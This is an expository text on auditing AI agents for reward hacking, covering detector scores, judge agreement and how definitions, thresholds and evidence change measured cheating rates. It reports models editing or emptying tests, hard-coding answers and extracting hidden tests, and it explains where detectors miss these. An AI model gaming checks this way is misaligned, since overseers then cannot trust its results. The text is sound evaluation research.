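G is the answer's reward minus the preferred answer's reward, divided by the reward gap between the preferred and rejected answers. C is how closely the answer's internal representation follows the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one. If the rejected answer earned 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 3.5, G would be 1.5. With a C of 0.2, the suspicion score would be 1.2.

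An answer that was better than the preferred one in an unfamiliar way could score as highly as a bad one, and the Auditor would then learn to treat it as an exploit. The test might not reveal this mistake, because its genuine answers come from the preferred pool. Beigi and colleagues call the exploits in their analysis "verified" but do not explain how they confirmed the 500 in the test.

To check whether the Auditor was itself taking a shortcut by simply measuring C, they built a test set in which genuine answers had a low C and exploits had a high one. The AUC of a detector that used only the direction fell from 0.64 to 0.43, which is worse than guessing, while the Auditor's fell only from 0.82 to 0.79. The Auditor was much less robust to new kinds of exploit. Its AUC was between 0.55 and 0.62 when it was trained and tested on different behaviours and one of them was cheating on code.

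The test's even split between genuine and exploitative answers also makes the detector look more reliable than it would be where exploits are rare. At the error rates for code, 94% of its flags would be correct with an even split. If one answer in 100 were an exploit, about 15% would be correct, the same as in the opening example. Late in training, exploits can outnumber genuine answers. Among the high-scoring code answers that Beigi and colleagues plotted, 303 were exploits and two were genuine, so false alarms would have been a tiny share of the flags.

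The Auditor also does not identify which feature an agent relies on. To measure error rates for methods that do, researchers need agents whose shortcuts they already know. The search agent described earlier would work, because Yang and colleagues planted the meaningless label that set off its searches. Researchers could check whether a method detects that agent's reliance on the label, and whether it raises a false alarm on an agent trained without the label. In a similar test, saliency maps did not reveal that the Pong agents depended on the opponent's paddle.

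An auditor who tests many features will also get false alarms by chance. If an agent ignores 100 features and the test for each has a 5% false-positive rate, about five will appear to matter. Repeating the test on fresh runs removes most of these false alarms, but an auditor who treats all reliance as exploitation will still flag legitimate features that the agent does use.

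## Why audits of the same agent disagree

To measure an audit's error rate, auditors need some runs whose correct labels are known. Without such runs, they can only compare their verdicts, which often differ. In *Incident-Arena*, the test of agents that repair faulty systems, four language models judged the same 2,272 runs for signs of cheating. Claude Opus 5 flagged 15.0% of them, and GPT-6 Astra flagged 68.3%.

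Audits of the same agent can disagree for four main reasons. Auditors may define exploitation differently, or share a definition but flag runs at different levels of suspicion. They may have seen different evidence. The material they had before the audit may also have influenced how they tested the agent or judged its work. The remedy depends on the cause. Auditors who use different cut-offs can agree on one, for example, but that won't resolve a disagreement about whether a failed attempt counts as exploitation.

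### Measuring agreement

The share of runs on which two auditors agree can mislead when exploitation is rare. If each flagged 5% of runs at random, they would agree on 90.5% of runs, almost always because neither had flagged anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far two auditors agree beyond what chance would produce, given how often each uses each label:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

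It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction for any number of auditors, and on a graded scale it can count a small difference between ratings as less disagreement than a large one.

### Different definitions

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, show how much a definition can change a count. They had a small language model, Qwen3-8B, make 173,561 attempts at programming contest problems. In some attempts it could edit the visible tests as well as its own solution. They labelled the attempts under two definitions. The broad one counts any shortcut in the final files, such as a deleted test or a hard-coded answer. The narrow one also requires the shortcut to work, meaning the solution passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones.

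Of the training attempts in which the model could edit the tests, 11,003 meet the broad definition and 294 meet the narrow one. Two auditors who agreed on every fact about these attempts could therefore publish exploitation rates that differ by a factor of 37. The evaluators' definitions of cheating, compared earlier, also differ on whether failed attempts count.

Auditors who agree that a shortcut occurred may still disagree about what kind it was. Jiang and colleagues asked an outside annotator to label 305 attempts without seeing the existing labels, most of which came from GPT-5.4. The annotator used a language model to help read the code but made every final decision. The two sets of labels agreed in 97.0% of cases on whether there was a shortcut (kappa 0.94), but in only 78.5% on the exact category. Most of the confusion was between hard-coding an output and treating a visible input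 as a special case, or between tampering with the tests and bypassing the evaluation some other way.

The category matters because it suggests the remedy. Making the test file read-only prevents an agent from editing it, but does nothing about hard-coded answers, which call for held-out tests.

In nine cases, the annotator disagreed with the labels about whether there was a shortcut. Five were edits to the test file that the annotator did not consider shortcuts, and two were borderline special cases. In the other two, the program always printed the same output, but that output was correct for every input, so the original label was wrong. Most of the nine disagreements were therefore about what counts as a shortcut. Jiang and colleagues chose the sample to cover every category, so the 97.0% agreement in the sample does not estimate agreement across the whole collection.

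### Different thresholds

Many audits produce a score and then need a cut-off. The table shows the share of the 2,272 runs that each judge scored above *Incident-Arena*'s cut-offs for an attempt (0.3) and an exploit (0.85).

| Judge | At least 0.3 | At least 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 3.2% |

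With GPT-6 Astra as the judge, an auditor could report either that about two thirds of the runs were suspicious or that about 3% were exploits. Both statements would be accurate, but calling either figure "the cheating rate" would be misleading.

The judges also use the scale differently. Kappa for the six pairs of judges runs from 0.12 to 0.67. For Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra it is only 0.20, yet the two put the runs in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.85 (1 would be identical order). This can happen because GPT-6 Astra flagged almost every run that Claude Opus 5.5 did, and many more. The overlap follows from the published shares. The two judges chose the same category for 51.0% of the runs, and GPT-6 Astra called only 31.7% honest, so both must have called at least 19.3% suspicious, out of the 20.2% that Claude Opus 5.5 flagged.

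A higher threshold for GPT-6 Astra would probably remove much of that disagreement. It would help less with Claude Opus 5, whose ranking matches GPT-6 Astra's less closely (0.63). An auditor with the raw scores can therefore compare rankings to check whether a dispute is mainly about the threshold. Rankings do not show which threshold is right, and *Incident-Arena* offers no evidence that any of the four judges is more accurate than the others. The comparison also leaves out 728 of the 3,000 runs, mostly because at least one model refused to judge them, and those runs may have been unusual.

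People disagree about borderline cases too, even when they have been trained. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on scores from a second model, which marked its answers against a list of criteria. They planted a bias by adding a bonus for certain answers, such as those that praise themselves. Five of the researchers then independently rated whether the shortcut was absent, weak or dominant in each of 120 answers. They did not know how far training had progressed or what score an answer had received.

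On average, two raters gave the same rating 85.1% of the time, and alpha was 0.90. All five raters agreed on 85 of the 120 answers, and on 34 of the other 35 their ratings differed by only one level. If they had been asked for a yes-or-no verdict, they would have disagreed on 17 answers with the cutoff between "absent" and "weak", and on 19 with the cutoff between "weak" and "dominant". These raters knew which shortcut to look for and had practised on examples, so auditors who have to discover a shortcut for themselves would probably agree less.

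The choice of cut-off can also change when an agent appears to have started exploiting its reward. Wang and colleagues dated the start to the first training step at which the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers containing the shortcut were both above their thresholds. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds. When the bias favoured certain closing phrases in medical answers, the start fell between steps 91 and 95 under every combination. When it favoured a three-part structure in another task, the start ranged from step 301 to step 443, because the model adopted the structure gradually. An auditor who examined that model at step 400 could have called it clean or compromised, depending on the thresholds.

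### Different evidence

*BAITBENCH* shows why it matters whether an auditor sees the whole record of a run or only the finished program. Its agents had to build programs that predict a value from a table of data, and they could check their score on a public test set as they worked. Each of its three tasks contains a shortcut that raises the public score but fails on a hidden test set:

- In one task, the same users appear in the training data and the public test, so the agent can look up a user's past values instead of predicting new ones from the other columns.
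- In another, each public test row has near-copies in the training data with exactly the same answer.
- In the third, the labels are coin flips. No honest method can reliably beat 50%, but an agent can try many programs and keep whichever best fits the public labels.

The agents did not have to use the shortcuts. The first two tasks also contain a real pattern to learn, and in the third an agent could report that there was nothing to find.

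Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged 1,258 runs by seven agents. Both judges received the agent's final program, its written summary, a record of its actions, and its public and hidden scores. They agreed on 93.6% of the runs (kappa 0.87). Agreement was above 96% on the two tasks with a real pattern but only 86.4% on the coin flips (kappa 0.52). Since both judges flagged few of the coin-flip runs, they would have agreed on about 72% of them by chance.

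The program an agent submits in the coin-flip task can look ordinary, because the exploitation lies in how the agent chose it. Both judges flagged 41 of these runs, and the evidence in all 41 came from the trajectory, not directly from the code. The steps they cited typically spanned about half of the run. An auditor who read only the final program would have had little reason to flag any of these runs.

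The judges had the same evidence, and *BAITBENCH* attributes their disagreements on the coin-flip task to different thresholds for noise. The smallest version of the task has only 20 public test rows, and random guessing gets at least 13 of them (65%) correct about 13% of the time. A judge therefore has to decide whether a score of 65% is luck or exploitation. GPT-5.4 was quicker to suspect exploitation. It flagged 47 coin-flip runs that Claude Opus 4.6 did not, while Claude Opus 4.6 flagged eight that GPT-5.4 did not.

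A filter can also limit what an auditor sees. Jiang and colleagues at first sent an attempt to their judge only if the model had passed or changed the visible tests and had submitted a solution of at least 20 characters. When they later examined most of the excluded attempts, they found another 8,413 shortcuts, about a quarter of the final total. In nearly half of these, the model had emptied or gutted the test file and submitted no solution. More judges would not have found these shortcuts, because the filter removed them before judging.

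### Different context

Some auditors read records and also create the situations in which they observe the agent. Petri, an auditing tool, automates this with three language models. An auditor model invents a scenario and plays the user and the surrounding software, a target model responds, and a judge model scores the result. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested whether the material given to the auditor model changes the result.

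Slater and colleagues tested coding agents for three behaviours: reward hacking, sycophancy (endorsing a faulty code change under pressure) and compliance with harmful requests. Some auditors got no extra material, and others got a real codebase to use as inspiration. A third group got transcripts of the target model on a related benchmark, along with the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark. For reward hacking, that benchmark consists of coding tasks that agents can pass only by cheating. The researchers ran about 20 audits for each combination of two auditor models and two targets. A panel of three other language models scored every audit from 1 to 10.

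The table gives the average reward-hacking scores.

| Auditor and target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

One team of auditors could conclude that Grok 4.5 almost never games its tests, and another that it almost always does. The choice of auditor model also affects the score. Without extra material, Grok 4.5 scored 1.7 when GPT-5.6 Sol audited it and 4.8 when another copy of Grok 4.5 did.

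The transcripts themselves seem to have contributed little. Most of the increase in scores remained when Slater and colleagues gave auditors only the abstract. The abstract describes ways in which agents cheat, such as deleting failing tests, and auditors may have used these descriptions to decide what kind of scenario to build. When auditors used different instructions, written by other researchers, transcripts no longer raised the scores, but a library of codebases still lowered them for three of the four pairs. Neither transcripts nor codebases had a consistent effect on sycophancy or harmful compliance.

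The judges agreed moderately well, with an alpha of 0.69 for reward hacking, 0.63 for harmful compliance and 0.75 for sycophancy. Since the same panel scored audits of every kind, differences between judges are unlikely to explain such large changes. But Slater and colleagues used no human judges, so they could not check whether people would have seen the same changes.

The material changed the scenarios that auditors built, and the targets probably behaved differently in them, so the experiment does not show that context biases an auditor's verdict on a fixed record. A high score in one scenario and a low score in another can both be correct. An auditor choosing between them has to judge which scenario is closer to deployment. With the codebase, Grok 4.5 built scenarios that the judges found more realistic, which favours the low scores. But the codebase may also have narrowed the range of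 scenarios the auditor tried, in which case the low scores partly reflect a weaker search for bad behaviour.

Context can also affect verdicts even when the work under review stays the same. Hu and colleagues found this when they told reviewing models that a submission had passed the default tests.

### Three results from one evaluation

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on how evaluators treat flagged runs. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In others, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

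| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Auditors can agree on what happened in every run and still report different results. Suppose a model attempts tasks of a certain length ten times, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four successes by cheating. Its success rate is 30% if the auditor counts cheating as failure, 50% if the auditor discards those runs, and 70% if the auditor counts them as successes. The model's 50% time horizon would then be shorter than the length of these tasks, equal to it or longer, respectively.

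Each treatment rests on an assumption that may be wrong. Counting cheating as failure understates what the model can do if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. It also turns every legitimate success wrongly flagged as cheating into a failure. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the runs assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly on hard tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

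METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might have had a different number of disputed runs.

### Conflicting feature-level audits

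Audits of the features an agent relies on can conflict for similar reasons. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods of explaining which features drive a model's predictions. The methods often disagreed, and practitioners often chose between them using ad hoc rules of thumb.

Two methods can rank the same features differently without either being wrong. Suppose a driving agent brakes harder as the value of 3a + b rises, and at some moment feature a is 1 and feature b is 10. A method that measures sensitivity will rank a first, because a one-unit change in a has three times the effect of the same change in b. A method that multiplies each sensitivity by the feature's current value will rank b first, because b contributes 10 of the 13 total. An auditor who reports only the "most important feature" omits the definition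 of importance that produced the ranking.

Audits also disagree when one auditor intervenes and another does not. Atrey and colleagues, for example, moved the tunnel in Breakout and got results that contradicted an explanation based on saliency maps. The intervention deserves more weight here because it tests that explanation directly.

The choice of labels can even reverse the verdict of a detector that reads a language model's internal activations. Jiang and colleagues trained such detectors on the attempts in which the model could edit its tests. One kind adds a question asking whether the model responded truthfully, fills in the answer "Yes", and reads the activations at that point. When trained on the broad definition, which counts failed shortcuts, it scored a shortcut higher than an honest attempt at the same problem 99% of the time. When trained on the narrow definition, which puts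 failed shortcuts in the same class as honest work, it did so only 18% of the time.

A detector trained on the broad definition, with as few positive examples as the narrow one has, still ranked the pair correctly 99% of the time. The reversal is therefore not explained by the narrow definition having far fewer positive examples. When both attempts had passed the visible tests, detectors trained on either definition scored at least 93%. Two auditors could use the same method on the same activations, agree about successful exploits, and give opposite verdicts on failed ones.

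Auditors may also disagree about whether retraining has removed a shortcut. Researchers compare methods for removing shortcuts on benchmarks with known spurious correlations. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that the best methods on one benchmark could perform poorly on another. Bell and colleagues concluded that some benchmarks do not meaningfully measure how well the methods work, and advised practitioners to choose a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to their own problem.

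### Shared errors

Auditors who agree can still be wrong, and a high kappa may mean that they make the same mistakes. Suppose two auditors each label 90% of runs correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of runs, and about 99% of the labels they agree on are correct. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every run, but 10% of their labels are wrong.

*BAITBENCH* includes a small check of its two judges against a human reader. A person labelled 31 runs, chosen mainly for their difficulty, without seeing the judges' verdicts. In 23 of these, the person reached a clear verdict and the judges agreed with each other, but the judges' verdict matched the person's in only 18. The judges therefore both disagreed with the person in about one in five of these cases, despite a kappa of 0.87 between them across all runs. The sample was too small and unusual to give a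 general error rate, and the person may have been wrong in some cases.

A third judge, GLM-5.2, agreed with GPT-5.4 on 96.4% of the runs and with Claude Opus 4.6 on 93.5%. Its developer made none of the agents, so bias towards a related model is a less likely explanation of the results. But all the judges apply the same definition, so adding another judge cannot reveal errors caused by that definition.

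The task with repeated users shows how such an error could arise. The original judges' instructions listed the overlap between users as an exploitable structure, and the hidden test contained only new users. Under that definition, an agent that looks up a user's past values is exploiting the benchmark. But a company making predictions about its existing customers would want the agent to use their history. Given how the researchers generated the data, the average of a user's four training rows should explain about 75% of the variation in that user's next value, compared with at most 40% for a model that uses only the other columns.

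Half of the agents were given a rule against gains from overlapping users, so an auditor has good grounds for objecting to their lookups. The other half were told only to get the lowest error without using the test labels, and looking up a user's values in the training data did not break that rule. An auditor who judged these agents by how well they would serve existing customers could call the lookups legitimate, even if every judge who followed the benchmark's instructions called them reward hacking.
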